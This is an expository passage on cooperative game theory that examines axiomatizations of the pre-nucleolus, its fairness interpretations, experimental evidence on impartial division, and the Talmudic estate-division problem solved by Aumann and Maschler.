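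The example also refutes a 1994 conjecture by Gurvich and colleagues that would have given a shortcut to Sobolev's theorem. They conjectured that every game is a reduced game, at the pre-nucleolus, of some larger game whose pre-kernel is a single point. Any non-empty, consistent solution inside the pre-kernel would then choose that point in the larger game, and so include the pre-nucleolus of the original game. Orshan and Sudhölter's solution lies inside the pre-kernel but excludes the pre-nucleolus of the cyclic game, so no such larger game exists for the cyclic game.

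This solution violates single-valuedness. Keeping only one endpoint would fix that but violate anonymity, because rotating the players by one place leaves the game unchanged but swaps the endpoints. Equal treatment alone would allow either endpoint, because only opposite players are substitutes in this game and they get the same amount. In Orshan's theorem, such a choice must therefore be ruled out by its consequences in other games.

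### Reconfirmation

The *reconfirmation property* can replace single-valuedness. Suppose x is in the solution of a game and the members of S renegotiate their payoffs in their reduced game at x. A solution has the reconfirmation property if every division y in the solution of the reduced game, combined with the old payoffs of the players outside S, is in the solution of the full game. The reduced game property, by contrast, ensures only that the members of S may keep their old payoffs.

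For a single-valued solution the two properties are equivalent, since both require that S get the same payoffs as before. Other solutions can have one without the other. The least core, for example, has the reconfirmation property but not the reduced game property. In the game with two separate partnerships, each worth 1, the least core allows player 1 to get 0.01 and player 2 to get 0.99. But in the reduced game after players 3 and 4 leave, players 1 and 2 each earn 0 alone and earn 1 together, so its least core contains only the equal split.

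Orshan and Sudhölter proved that, when the universe of players is infinite, the pre-nucleolus is the only solution that satisfies non-emptiness, covariance, equal treatment and reconfirmation. The main step is to show that these axioms allow only one payoff vector in each game. They take any game v and give every player a twin. In the new game, a group S together with all its members' twins earns v(S), and any coalition that includes a player without their twin suffers a very large loss. A player and their twin are substitutes, so they get the same payoff at any z in the solution.

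Now let the twins leave with their payoffs. Each remaining player needs their own twin, so a coalition S can earn v(S) − z(S). This is the original game with z_i subtracted for each player i in the coalition. If x is in the solution of the original game, then by covariance x − z is in the solution of the reduced game. By reconfirmation, giving x − z to the original players and z to the twins is in the solution of the game with twins. Each player and their twin must still get the same payoff, so x_i − z_i = z_i for every player i, and x = 2z. This holds for every x in the solution with the same z, so the solution contains at most one x.

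The pre-kernel fails at this step. In the two-by-two market with twins, eight players earn 2 together, and giving each of them ¼ is in the pre-kernel. If the four twins leave with ¼ each, the pre-kernel of the remaining game also allows ¾ for each original seller and −¼ for each original buyer, which corresponds to (1, 1, 0, 0) in the original market. The pre-kernel of the eight-player game doesn't allow this, because a seller would get ¾ and their twin ¼ although the two are substitutes.

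Once the solution is single-valued, reconfirmation implies the reduced game property, and Orshan's theorem completes the proof. Anonymity can't replace equal treatment here, because the positive core satisfies anonymity and all the other axioms. Reconfirmation is a strong axiom because it requires an agreement to survive every change that the rule allows a smaller group to make. When the game contains twins, this rules out a solution with several points, so someone who is content with a range of acceptable divisions has little reason to accept the axiom.

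### Comparison with the core and the Shapley value

The core also has the reduced game property, because reducing a game can't create a positive excess where there was none. It has the converse reduced game property too. Suppose that for every pair of players, the restriction of x to the pair is in the core of their reduced game. Let S be any coalition with a member i and an outsider j. In the reduced game of i and j, player i alone can obtain at least v(S) − x(S \ {i}) by cooperating with the rest of S and giving them their payoffs under x. Player i must therefore get at least that much under x, so x(S) is at least v(S).

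Many solutions satisfy the reduced game property, so on its own it does little to distinguish between them. Meinhardt (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus*, argues that a recent method for computing the nucleolus of convex games fails because core and pre-kernel points are also preserved under the reduction.

As Iñarra and colleagues observe, the core satisfies all of Sobolev's axioms except single-valuedness, though it may be empty. For games with a non-empty core, Peleg characterised the core by non-emptiness, the reduced game property, the requirement that each player i receives at least v({i}), and *superadditivity*. Superadditivity means that if x is in the solution of one game and y is in the solution of another with the same players, then x + y is in the solution of the game formed by adding each coalition's worths in the two games. Sudhölter and Peleg's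 *A Note on an Axiomatization of the Core of Market Games* (2002) used a symmetric four-player game to show that a symmetry axiom in a related characterisation was unnecessary.

The pre-nucleolus is not superadditive. Suppose v(N) in the three-player game is 60 instead of 42, so that the pre-nucleolus is (10, 20, 30). In a second game, the three players earn 20 together and smaller coalitions earn nothing, so each player gets 6⅔. The pre-nucleolus of the combined game is (20, 25, 35), but superadditivity would require it to be the sum of the two pre-nucleoli, (16⅔, 26⅔, 36⅔).

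The Shapley value satisfies single-valuedness, covariance and anonymity, so only the reduced game separates it from the pre-nucleolus in Sobolev's list. Hart and Mas-Colell proposed another reduced game, in which the departing player's pay depends on who does the hiring. If player i leaves, a coalition S has

v(S ∪ {i}) − (what the solution pays i in the game played only by S and i).

They proved that the Shapley value is the only single-valued solution that satisfies covariance, equal treatment and the reduced game property for these games. Sobolev had characterised the Shapley value with a different reduced game. In his version, player i's payoff is fixed, as in the Davis–Maschler version, but the worth of a coalition S is a weighted average of what S would have if it hires player i at that payoff and what it would have without i. The weight on hiring i is s/(n − 1), where s is the number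 of players in S and n is the number in the original game.

In the game with 42 to divide, the Shapley value is (9, 14, 19). The table shows what happens when player 1 leaves and players 2 and 3 share any surplus or shortfall equally.

| Reduced game | Player 2 alone | Player 3 alone | Both | Payoffs of 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis–Maschler, starting from (4, 14, 24) | 16 | 26 | 38 | 14 and 24 |
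| Davis–Maschler, starting from (9, 14, 19) | 11 | 21 | 33 | 11½ and 21½ |
| Hart–Mas-Colell, starting from (9, 14, 19) | 10 | 15 | 33 | 14 and 19 |
| Sobolev's average, starting from (9, 14, 19) | 5½ | 10½ | 33 | 14 and 19 |

In the Hart–Mas-Colell version, player 2 has to split the 20 equally with player 1 and keeps 10, because neither could earn anything alone. In the Davis–Maschler version, player 2 pays player 1 the agreed 9 and keeps 11. Sobolev's average uses the same payment of 9 but gives player 2 only half the benefit of hiring player 1.

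Sobolev's reduced game, like Davis and Maschler's, keeps the departing player's payoff fixed, but it uses an average to determine what a coalition of the remaining players can obtain. Together with covariance, anonymity and single-valuedness, consistency yields the pre-nucleolus if each coalition can count on its best option for cooperating with outsiders, and the Shapley value if it can count only on Sobolev's average. Consistency therefore supports the pre-nucleolus over the Shapley value only for someone who already has a reason to prefer the Davis–Maschler account of what the remaining players can do.

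## The pre-nucleolus and pre-kernel as accounts of fair division

Maschler, Peleg and Shapley supported the nucleolus with a story about an arbitrator whom the players ask to divide v(N). The arbitrator measures each coalition's dissatisfaction by its excess and first makes the largest excess as small as possible. If several divisions do this equally well, the arbitrator tells the worst-treated coalitions that nothing more can be done for them but that others can still gain. The arbitrator then minimizes the second-largest excess among these divisions, and so on.

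The story justifies the pre-nucleolus only if we accept that an impartial arbitrator should decide by looking at complaints, that the excess v(S) − x(S) measures the complaint of coalition S, that complaints of different coalitions are comparable, and that the coalition with the largest complaint has absolute priority over the rest.

### Coalitions in the place of persons

The political philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who are worst off. Iñarra and colleagues describe the nucleolus as this idea applied to a society of coalitions, each with its own welfare.

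Making the worst-off coalition as well off as possible can lead to a very different division from doing the same for the worst-off person. In the game with 42 to divide, the equal split gives the worst-off person 14, more than any other division does. The pre-nucleolus gives player 1 only 4, because {2, 3} is the worst-treated coalition at the equal split. In the glove game, it gives two of the three players nothing.

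Rawls's reasons don't apply to coalitions either, because they depend on persons being separate, so that one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. Coalitions overlap, and a coalition has no welfare apart from that of its members. But the members of a coalition S do have a claim, since they could earn v(S) on their own. The pre-nucleolus makes more sense as a rule for settling conflicting claims than for helping the badly off. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, similarly describe the core as protecting the property rights of individuals and groups.

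This defence no longer applies once every claim has been met. In the three-city game, an equal split of the savings gives each city 73⅓, which is in the core, so no group of cities gets less than it could save alone. The pre-nucleolus still gives city 1 less than this, so that every pair gains equally over what it could save alone. An arbitrator who prefers this division needs a reason why pairs, rather than individual cities, should gain equally, and each group's entitlement to what it can earn alone doesn't provide one.

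### The argument from axioms

Someone who rejects the arbitrator story could still accept the solutions because of the axioms in Sobolev's and Peleg's theorems. Equal treatment is the easiest of these axioms to accept, at least if need and effort are irrelevant.

Covariance is more controversial than it looks. Requiring that the solution not depend on the unit of money is harmless, but the axiom also implies that a player who brings an extra 10 to every coalition keeps all of it. Someone who thinks partners should pool everything they bring will reject this. Accepting the axiom therefore means accepting part of the view that people are entitled to what they can earn without others.

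The argument for consistency is that a fair settlement should stay the same if the parties, or even only two of them, return to the same arbitrator. But the axiom requires a definition of what those two could earn if they disagreed, and replacing Davis and Maschler's definition with Hart and Mas-Colell's leads to the Shapley value.

Peleg's axioms avoid comparing one person's utility with another's, but they assume a common unit of money. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose of the comparison. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, distinguished two purposes that comparing utilities can serve in a negotiation, efficiency (making the total as large as possible) and equity in sharing the profit. In a TU game the players measure the total in money, so efficiency raises no difficulty, but equity does. If a rich person and a poor person can earn 100 together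 and nothing apart, the pre-nucleolus and pre-kernel both give each of them 50, which probably matters much more to the poor person.

An arbitrator can reply that a dollar owed counts the same whoever is owed it. Courts often take this view when they award damages, and it requires no assumptions about anyone's utility. But the arbitrator can then no longer call the excess a measure of dissatisfaction, because the same shortfall can leave two people dissatisfied to very different degrees. So the pre-kernel and the pre-nucleolus can serve as rules for dividing money without comparisons of utility, but not as rules for making people equally content.

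### Whether the largest complaint should come first

In a later survey, Maschler asked why it should be better to reduce a few very large complaints slightly than to reduce many others substantially. He concluded, "It is the lexicographic order that is hard to motivate" (quoted in Sudhölter and Peleg, 1998, *Nucleoli as maximizers of collective satisfaction functions*).

Every player belongs to the same number of coalitions, so the total of all coalitions' payoffs is the same at every pre-imputation, and so is the total of their excesses. In the game with 42 to divide, the six excesses always add up to −36. An arbitrator therefore can't reduce the total complaint, only move it from some coalitions to others.

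Economists often compare distributions with the same total by the *Lorenz order*. To apply it here, we take the largest complaint, the sum of the two largest, the sum of the three largest, and so on. One division dominates another if none of its sums is larger than the other's corresponding sum and at least one is smaller. The table gives these sums for three divisions of the 42.

| Division | Largest | Two largest | Three | Four | Five | All six |
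|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split (14, 14, 14) | 12 | 14 | 6 | −8 | −22 | −36 |
| Shapley value (9, 14, 19) | 7 | 9 | 6 | −3 | −17 | −36 |
| Pre-nucleolus (4, 14, 24) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −12 | −36 |

No division dominates any of the three. The pre-nucleolus makes the pairs' complaints equal but leaves the single players' complaints far apart, while the equal split does the opposite.

Sudhölter and Peleg call the set of all undominated divisions the maximal satisfaction solution. The pre-nucleolus always belongs to it, since a division that dominated the pre-nucleolus would have a lexicographically smaller list of excesses. The Shapley value can fall outside it. In their example, {4}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and all four players together each earn 12, every other coalition earns 0, and the Shapley value is (1, −1, 5, 7). Moving 1 from player 4 to player 3 gives a division that dominates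 the Shapley value. The largest excess falls from 8 to 7 and the second-largest rises from 5 to 6, so the sum of the two stays at 13, and the sum of the k largest excesses does not increase for any larger k.

Sudhölter and Peleg choose among undominated divisions with a *collective satisfaction function*, which gives each division a single score and always ranks a division above those it dominates. One such function multiplies the largest complaint by the largest weight, the second-largest by a smaller weight, and so on, and ranks divisions with lower sums higher. This is a weighted version of the Gini index, the common measure of income inequality. Kohlberg showed in 1972 that the nucleolus minimises a sum of this kind, and Sudhölter and Peleg gave a new proof that also yields estimates of the weights.

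The weights make all the difference, as three choices for the game with 42 to divide show. Lower scores are better.

| Weights, from the largest complaint to the smallest | Equal split | Shapley value | Pre-nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 254 | 149 | 44 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | −34 | −34 | −34 |
| 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 0 | −52 | −32 | −12 |

All three sets of weights respect the Lorenz order. The first makes the pre-nucleolus the best division, the third makes the equal split the best, and the second ranks the two equally. The derivation shows that the pre-nucleolus never violates a standard test of equality, which answers part of Maschler's worry. But the pre-nucleolus is best only if the weights fall steeply. Steeply falling weights are a milder form of absolute priority for the largest complaint, so someone who doubted that priority has no new reason to accept it.

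### Complaints of small and large groups

Suppose that two people could gain a total of $10 by leaving, and that twenty other people could also gain a total of $10. The plain excess is the same for both groups, so their complaints count equally. But the two people could gain $5 each, while the twenty could gain only 50 cents each and might not think that worth the effort of organizing.

The per capita pre-nucleolus, which divides each excess by the number of members, takes this into account. In the game with 42 to divide, it changes nothing because the pairs still have the largest complaints. It matters when there is more to share. If the total rises to 80 and the pairs can still earn 20, 30 and 40, the pre-nucleolus is (20, 25, 35). Player 1 and the pair {2, 3} each get 20 more than they could earn alone, but players 2 and 3 have to share their 20. The per capita version moves money from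 player 1 to players 2 and 3, giving (16⅔, 26⅔, 36⅔). Every pair then gets 23⅓ more than it could earn on its own, or 11⅔ per person.

Whether to measure a complaint in total or per person depends on what a complaint is. If it is a feeling, or a motive for leaving, the amount per person seems the natural measure. If it is an unpaid claim, the arbitrator needs 10 to settle it, however many people make the claim. Dividing by the number of members also assumes that they would share the gain equally, which the game does not require. Iñarra and colleagues describe the SD-nucleolus, a variant by Arin and Katsev that allows unequal divisions of a coalition's excess.

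Equal treatment limits which weights we can choose. Kleppe and colleagues proved that a weighted pre-nucleolus or pre-kernel treats interchangeable players equally exactly when, for any given set of players, a coalition's weight depends only on its size. Giving more weight to coalitions with poorer members, for example, would in some games give two people different payoffs for identical contributions.

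The axioms can't settle the choice among the remaining weights, because Kleppe and colleagues also showed that the same lists of axioms characterise each weighted version if we adjust the reduced game to its weights. The standard reduced game favours the plain excess because it compares outside options in the same plain units. The per capita division of the 80, for example, fails the standard consistency test. If player 3 leaves with 36⅔, player 1 can earn nothing alone in the reduced game, and player 2 can earn 3⅓ by hiring player 3. Players 1 and 2 have 43⅓ to divide, so they would get 20 and 23⅓ instead of 16⅔ and 26⅔.

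One could also measure complaints by the ratio of worth to payoff. Zhang and colleagues imagine three companies that could earn 10, 1,000 and 1,000 alone but get 2, 992 and 200. The first two have equal excesses because each has lost 8, but that is four-fifths of what the first could earn alone and less than one per cent of what the second could. The first company has the same ratio as the third, which has lost 800. Zhang and colleagues think that both measures capture something and propose a weighted average of the two. However, the resulting division can depend on the unit of money, because counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the differences by 100 and leaves the ratios unchanged.

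### What a coalition can deny to others

The excess also does not measure the harm a coalition could do by refusing to cooperate. In the glove game, the two owners of right gloves have no complaint at (0, 0, 1), although together they could leave player 3 with nothing.

Sudhölter (1997), in *The Modified Nucleolus*, takes this blocking power into account. The blocking power of S is v(N) − v(N \ S), the part of the total that would disappear if S withdrew and the others earned what they could. In the glove game, player 3 has a blocking power of 1, and so do the two right-glove owners together. The *modified nucleolus* makes the largest difference between the excesses of any two coalitions as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. This accounts for blocking power because a coalition's excess in terms of blocking power is the excess of the players outside it with the sign reversed.

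At (0, 0, 1), a pair with a left and a right glove has the highest excess, 0, and player 3 alone has the lowest, −1, so the largest difference is 1. At the modified nucleolus, (¼, ¼, ½), the highest excess is ¼ and the lowest is −½, so the largest difference falls to ¾.

Many people will find this division fairer, but it isn't in the core. Player 3 and one right-glove owner could sell a pair for 1, but together they get only ¾. The right-glove owners have a strong position only if they can trust each other to refuse such a deal. Sudhölter proved that the modified nucleolus of a convex game is in the core, so convex games don't have this conflict. For other games, an arbitrator has to decide whether the ability to block an agreement deserves a reward, since the word "complaint" doesn't settle that.

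### When a larger total leaves someone with less

People who divide a sum usually expect that if there is more to share and nothing else changes, nobody will get less. Megiddo was the first to show that the nucleolus can violate this condition, known as *aggregate monotonicity*.

In one four-player example, {3, 4} and {2, 3, 4} each earn 24, {1, 3, 4} earns 40, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} each earn 48, and every other coalition except the grand coalition earns nothing.

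| v(N) | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 84 | 22 | 22 | 20 | 20 |

Player 1 loses 2 when the total rises by 12. The coalitions with the largest excess are {3, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, so these three coalitions must gain equally. Players 3 and 4 must therefore gain 4 each, and players 1 and 2 must gain 4 together. At the next-largest excess, {2} and {1, 3, 4} must gain equally, so each gains 6. Since players 3 and 4 together gain 8, player 1 must lose 2 for {1, 3, 4} to gain 6.

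Player 1 would have good reason to sabotage the improvement. The per capita pre-nucleolus avoids this result and also lies in the core whenever the core is not empty, so core membership is not the cause. It divides any increase in the total equally, because if everyone here gets 3 more, the excess per member falls by 3 in every coalition and the ranking of complaints stays the same. Aggregate monotonicity is therefore a strong argument for the per capita version over the plain one.

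*Coalitional monotonicity* is more demanding. It requires that if the worth of one coalition rises and nothing else changes, none of its members lose. The Shapley value satisfies this condition. De Clippel and Rozen note that the nucleolus satisfies it for three players, but Hokari found that the nucleolus can violate it in convex games with four. With five or more players, no rule that always chooses from the core when the core is non-empty satisfies the condition. Iñarra and colleagues credit this theorem to Young (1985).

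Two five-player games, each with a single point in its core, show that a rule that always selects from the core when it can must sometimes make players worse off when only coalitions containing them earn more. In the first game, {3, 5} and {1, 2, 3} earn 3, while {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5} earn 9. All five players together earn 11, and other coalitions earn nothing. The five smaller coalitions form a balanced collection with weights of ⅓, and their weighted earnings add up to 11, so a core division must give each of them exactly what it earns. The only such division is (0, 1, 2, 7, 1). If {1, 2, 4, 5} and the grand coalition instead both earn 12, the same argument leaves only (3, 0, 0, 6, 3). Players 2 and 4 each lose 1, although both belong to the only two coalitions whose earnings rose.

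Anyone who thinks that groups are entitled to what they can earn must therefore accept some violations of coalitional monotonicity. Zhou proved that the nucleolus satisfies a weaker condition, that the total payoff of a coalition S can't fall if only the worth of S rises. For the pre-nucleolus, suppose that x was the solution before the rise and that S gets less in total at another division y. Then S has a larger complaint at y than at x, and the rise adds the same amount to both complaints. Since x already had the better list of complaints, it still does after the rise, so y can't be the new solution. An individual member of S can still lose, even though S as a group does not.

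### What impartial people choose

The arbitrator story is about what an impartial person would do, and de Clippel and Rozen put people in that position in an experiment at Brown University. Subjects divided money among three other people and were paid the same whatever they chose. The subjects saw what each pair of recipients could earn and what all three could earn together. A recipient alone always earned nothing. Each subject faced seven such games.

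The experiment had three versions. In the first, 89 subjects divided money among recipients who had earned objects by answering quiz questions, and the worth of a group depended on how well its members' objects matched. In the second, 112 subjects faced the same games, but the recipients had received their objects at random. In both versions, one randomly chosen decision determined what the recipients were paid. In the third, 85 subjects advised three imaginary musicians, who could perform as duos or as a trio for ten times the amounts in the other versions. One of the seven games was completely symmetric, and the analysis leaves out the 12 subjects who divided the money in that game unequally.

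The table compares the average choices in four games with the two solutions. The amounts for the musicians are divided by ten.

| Pairs 12, 13, 23; total | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Average with quiz | Average for musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 0, 0; 60 | 30, 30, 0 | 30, 30, 0 | 24.30, 24.36, 11.34 | 24.85, 25.61, 9.54 |
| 40, 40, 0; 40 | 26.67, 6.67, 6.67 | 40, 0, 0 | 17.70, 11.42, 10.88 | 21.69, 8.93, 9.38 |
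| 80, 60, 40; 90 | 40, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 10 | 34.02, 29.04, 26.94 | 37.35, 29.59, 23.06 |
| 40, 40, 0; 70 | 36.67, 16.67, 16.67 | 40, 15, 15 | 27.71, 21.57, 20.72 | 33.06, 18.23, 18.71 |

The second row shows the glove game with 40 at stake, in which player 1 owns the scarce glove. The nucleolus gives player 1 all 40, while the subjects in the quiz version gave that player less than half.

On average, subjects gave nearly equal amounts to interchangeable recipients and more to those who contributed more, and a recipient's payoff rose when the relevant worths rose. As the first row shows, they did not give zero to a recipient who added nothing to any coalition, although both the Shapley value and the nucleolus do. Their choices were also close to additive. Only the total changes between the second and fourth rows, from 40 to 70. In the quiz version, player 1's average rose by 10.01, from 17.70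 to 27.71, which is almost exactly a third of the extra 30. The nucleolus leaves player 1 at 40 and gives the whole increase to the other two players.

De Clippel and Rozen found that a mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value describes the averages well. The weight on the Shapley value was about 0.37 in the first two versions and 0.61 for the musicians. A mixture of the equal split and the nucleolus would fit worse. In the first row, subjects in the quiz version moved 43% of the way from the equal split towards the division that the Shapley value and the nucleolus both give. In the glove game they moved 33% of the way towards the Shapley value, but only 16% of the way towards the nucleolus.

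The pattern is the same for individual choices. The nucleolus best described the choices of 3.8% of the subjects in the quiz version, 5.9% in the random version and 8.3% in the musicians version. The mixture best described about nine in ten. Its adjustable weight gives it an advantage, but allowing only four values of the weight didn't change any subject's classification.

Some people seem to recognise the reasoning behind the nucleolus but hesitate to apply it fully. In one of the musicians' games, the pairs could earn 400, 400 and 200, and the trio 500. Twenty-one subjects chose (300, 100, 100), which is the nucleolus and the only point in the core. In the musicians' version of the glove game, only five of these 21 gave the two weaker musicians nothing, as the nucleolus does.

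A player acting alone earned nothing in all of these games, so the results couldn't show how people treat individual earnings. D'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, varied those earnings in two online experiments with 75 and 74 participants, who divided 60 pieces of gold among three video-game players. Interchangeable players got equal amounts in 87% of the relevant divisions, but only 11% of divisions gave nothing to a player who contributed nothing. The divisions also violated additivity, which had held up well in the earlier experiment.

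Participants also gave much more weight to what a player could earn alone than the Shapley value does. In several games, players A and B had the same Shapley value but A could earn more alone, and the unequal divisions mostly favoured A. This suggests that participants gave more weight to a loss to one identifiable person than to an equal loss to a group. The per capita version ranks positive complaints in the same way. But many participants didn't treat individual earnings as a full entitlement. In one game, the players could earn 30, 20 and 10 alone and gained nothing by cooperating. Covariance and equal treatment then require each player to keep their own earnings, but at least a third of the participants divided the 60 equally.

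The setting may explain some of this, since one participant remarked that players of such games usually split their loot evenly. The participants' opinions count against the claim that any impartial person would reason like the arbitrator in the story, though opinions formed in a few minutes can't show that a rule is unfair. Neither experiment tested consistency, which would require people to divide money again after some of the recipients had left, so there is no comparable evidence about the axiom that Sobolev's and Peleg's theorems most depend on.

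## Dividing an estate among creditors

The reduced game property requires that an agreement still hold when any two of the parties renegotiate it. A ruling about 1,800 years old in the Mishna, the law code at the core of the Babylonian Talmud, appears to meet the same condition. A man has promised his three wives 100, 200 and 300 in their marriage contracts, and he dies leaving less than the 600 he owes. The Mishna gives the division for estates of three sizes.

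| Estate | Wife 1 (claims 100) | Wife 2 (claims 200) | Wife 3 (claims 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The first row is an equal split and the last is proportional to the claims, but the middle row is neither. According to *Game Theory in the Talmud* (Aumann, 2002), many authorities rejected the ruling, and one modern scholar suspected copying errors. Aumann and Maschler showed in *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* (1985) that each row is the nucleolus of a game among the creditors.

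### The estate game

Let E be the estate, d_i the claim of creditor i, and d(S) the total claims of a coalition S. The worth of S is what remains after everyone outside S collects in full, or 0 if nothing remains:

v(S) = max { 0, E − d(N \ S) }.

Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces this game to O'Neill (1982). The worth of a coalition S can also be written as max { 0, d(S) − L }, where L is the shortfall, the amount by which total claims exceed the estate. A coalition can count on its own claims minus the whole shortfall, or zero if the shortfall is larger.

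With an estate of 200, the shortfall is 400. Wives 2 and 3 together claim 500, so their coalition is worth 100. Every other coalition except the grand coalition claims at most 400, so it is worth nothing.

| Coalition | Worth | Gets at (50, 75, 75) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| {2, 3} | 100 | 150 | −50 |
| {2} | 0 | 75 | −75 |
| {3} | 0 | 75 | −75 |
| {1, 2} | 0 | 125 | −125 |
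| {1, 3} | 0 | 125 | −125 |

The excesses of {1} and {2, 3} add up to −100 however the wives divide the 200. The larger of the two is therefore at least −50, and it equals −50 only when wife 1 gets 50. Wives 2 and 3 then have 150 to share. The next-largest excess is the larger of −x₂ and −x₃, which is smallest when each gets 75. So (50, 75, 75) is the pre-nucleolus. It is also the nucleolus, because it gives nobody less than they are worth alone.

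The other rows work in the same way. With an estate of 100, every coalition except the one of all three wives is worth 0, so they are interchangeable and share equally. With an estate of 300, {1, 3} is worth 100 and {2, 3} is worth 200. At (50, 100, 150), each wife alone has the same excess as the coalition of the other two, namely −50 for wife 1, −100 for wife 2 and −150 for wife 3.

The core does not help a court choose among the divisions it would seriously consider, because it contains every division of the estate that gives each creditor at least 0 and at most their claim. If nobody outside S gets more than their claim, S gets at least E − d(N \ S), so it has no complaint.

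### The contested garment

Another passage of the Mishna concerns two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The first gets three-quarters and the second gets one-quarter. The medieval commentator Rashi explained that the second person concedes half the garment, so only the other half is in dispute, and they split that half equally.

The *contested garment rule* applies this reasoning to any two claims. Each claimant concedes whatever part of the estate exceeds their own claim, and the two divide the rest equally. Creditor i therefore gets

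max { 0, E − d_j } + ½ ( E − max { 0, E − d_i } − max { 0, E − d_j } ).

Both sides may concede something. Aumann cites a Talmudic inheritance case in which one party claims half the estate and the other claims two-thirds, so the first concedes a half and the second concedes a third. They split the remaining sixth equally and end up with 5/12 and 7/12.

The wives' awards from the estate of 200 follow this rule for every pair when we add the pair's two awards and divide the sum again using their original claims.

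| Wives | Awards together | Conceded | Split equally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 125 | 25 to wife 2 | 100 | 50 and 75 |
| 1 and 3 | 125 | 25 to wife 3 | 100 | 50 and 75 |
| 2 and 3 | 150 | nothing | 150 | 75 and 75 |

### Aumann and Maschler's theorem

Whenever the creditors' claims total at least the value of the estate, there is exactly one way to divide the estate so that every two creditors split their combined award by the contested garment rule. This division is the nucleolus of the estate game.

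The proof by Iñarra and colleagues has two steps. The first shows that at most one division can agree with the contested garment rule on every pair. Under this rule, neither creditor's award falls when the estate grows. With claims of 100 and 300, for example, they share the first 100 equally, the next 200 all goes to the larger claim, and they share the last 100 equally. Suppose two different divisions, x and y, both agreed with the rule on every pair. They add up to the same estate, so some creditor i gets more under x than under y, and some creditor j gets less. If i and j together get at least as much under x as under y, then j can't get less under x. If they together get less under x, then i can't get more under x. Either way we have a contradiction.

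The second step shows that the nucleolus agrees with the rule on every pair. Let x be the nucleolus and consider the reduced game for creditors i and j. To find what i can obtain alone in that game, suppose i hires a group Q of the other creditors at their payoffs in x, and let R be the creditors, apart from j, whom i does not hire. Since the payoffs in x add up to E, creditor i can keep

v({i} ∪ Q) − x(Q) = max { −x(Q), x_i + x_j − d_j − (d(R) − x(R)) }.

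The nucleolus is in the core, so everyone's payoff is between 0 and their claim. The first term is therefore largest when i hires nobody, and it is then 0. The second is largest when i hires everybody except j, and it is then x_i + x_j − d_j. So i alone is worth

max { 0, x_i + x_j − d_j }

in the reduced game, which is exactly what j concedes when the two divide x_i + x_j. By the reduced game property, x gives i and j the nucleolus of their reduced game. Each of them gets what the other concedes plus half of the remainder, which is the contested garment rule.

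The same argument applies to the pre-kernel, which also has the reduced game property and gives each of two players their own worth plus half the remainder. We only need to check that pre-kernel payoffs lie between 0 and the claims. A creditor who joins a coalition adds nothing while the coalition's total claims, including theirs, are below L, and adds their full claim once the other members' claims exceed L. The game is therefore convex and hence zero-monotonic, so pre-kernel payoffs can't be negative.

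No creditor gets more than their claim at a pre-kernel point, by the reverse of the earlier argument about a player who gets less than they add to every coalition. A creditor k who got more than their claim would get more than they add to any coalition. The largest excess would then be positive, and only coalitions without k would have it, so their members would have larger surpluses over k than k has over them. Every pre-kernel point therefore agrees with the contested garment rule on every pair of creditors. Only one division does, so the pre-kernel contains only the pre-nucleolus. The two solutions coincide in every convex game, but here we can prove it by considering two creditors at a time.

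### Half of each claim

The theorem also gives a simple rule for dividing the estate. If the estate is no more than half the total claims, all creditors get the same amount, except that nobody gets more than half of their claim. If the estate is larger, all creditors lose the same amount, except that nobody loses more than half of their claim.

With an estate of 400, the wives share a shortfall of 200. An equal loss of 66⅔ would cost wife 1 more than half of her 100, so her loss is capped at 50 and the other two lose 75 each. They get 50, 125 and 225. Their losses equal the awards from an estate of 200. Thomson calls such a rule *self-dual* because it divides a shortfall in the same way as an estate of the same size.

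*How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* (Schecter, 2012) describes Kaminski's physical model, which makes the recipe easy to see. Each creditor has a glass with a lower and an upper chamber, each holding half the claim, and a thin stem between them. All the glasses have the same height and width, so smaller claims have longer stems. A thin tube connects the glasses at the bottom. If we pour in an amount of liquid equal to the estate, it rises to the same level in every glass. For two creditors, the amounts in the glasses are the shares given by the contested garment rule. With more creditors, any two glasses still have the same level, so every pair of creditors divides its combined share by the rule. Any other division would leave at least two glasses at different levels.

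### Comparison with proportional division

Most modern bankruptcy law divides an estate in proportion to the claims. The next table compares the two rules for the same three creditors.

| Estate | Pre-nucleolus | Proportional division |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 16⅔, 33⅓, 50 |
| 200 | 50, 75, 75 | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 |
| 300 | 50, 100, 150 | 50, 100, 150 |
| 400 | 50, 125, 225 | 66⅔, 133⅓, 200 |
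| 500 | 66⅔, 166⅔, 266⅔ | 83⅓, 166⅔, 250 |

The rules agree when the estate is half the total claims, since everyone then gets half of their claim. The pre-nucleolus favors the smallest claim when the estate is smaller than this and the largest claim when it is larger.

Proportional division fails the contested garment test. At an estate of 200, it gives wives 1 and 2 a total of 100. Each of them claims all of that, so the contested garment rule would give them 50 each instead of 33⅓ and 66⅔. But *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, a textbook chapter, points out that proportional division has its own kind of consistency: any group of creditors who pool their proportional awards and divide them again proportionally will get the same amounts. Consistency therefore does not favour either rule. The two rules already differ when there are two creditors, in whether the undisputed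 part of the estate is set aside first.

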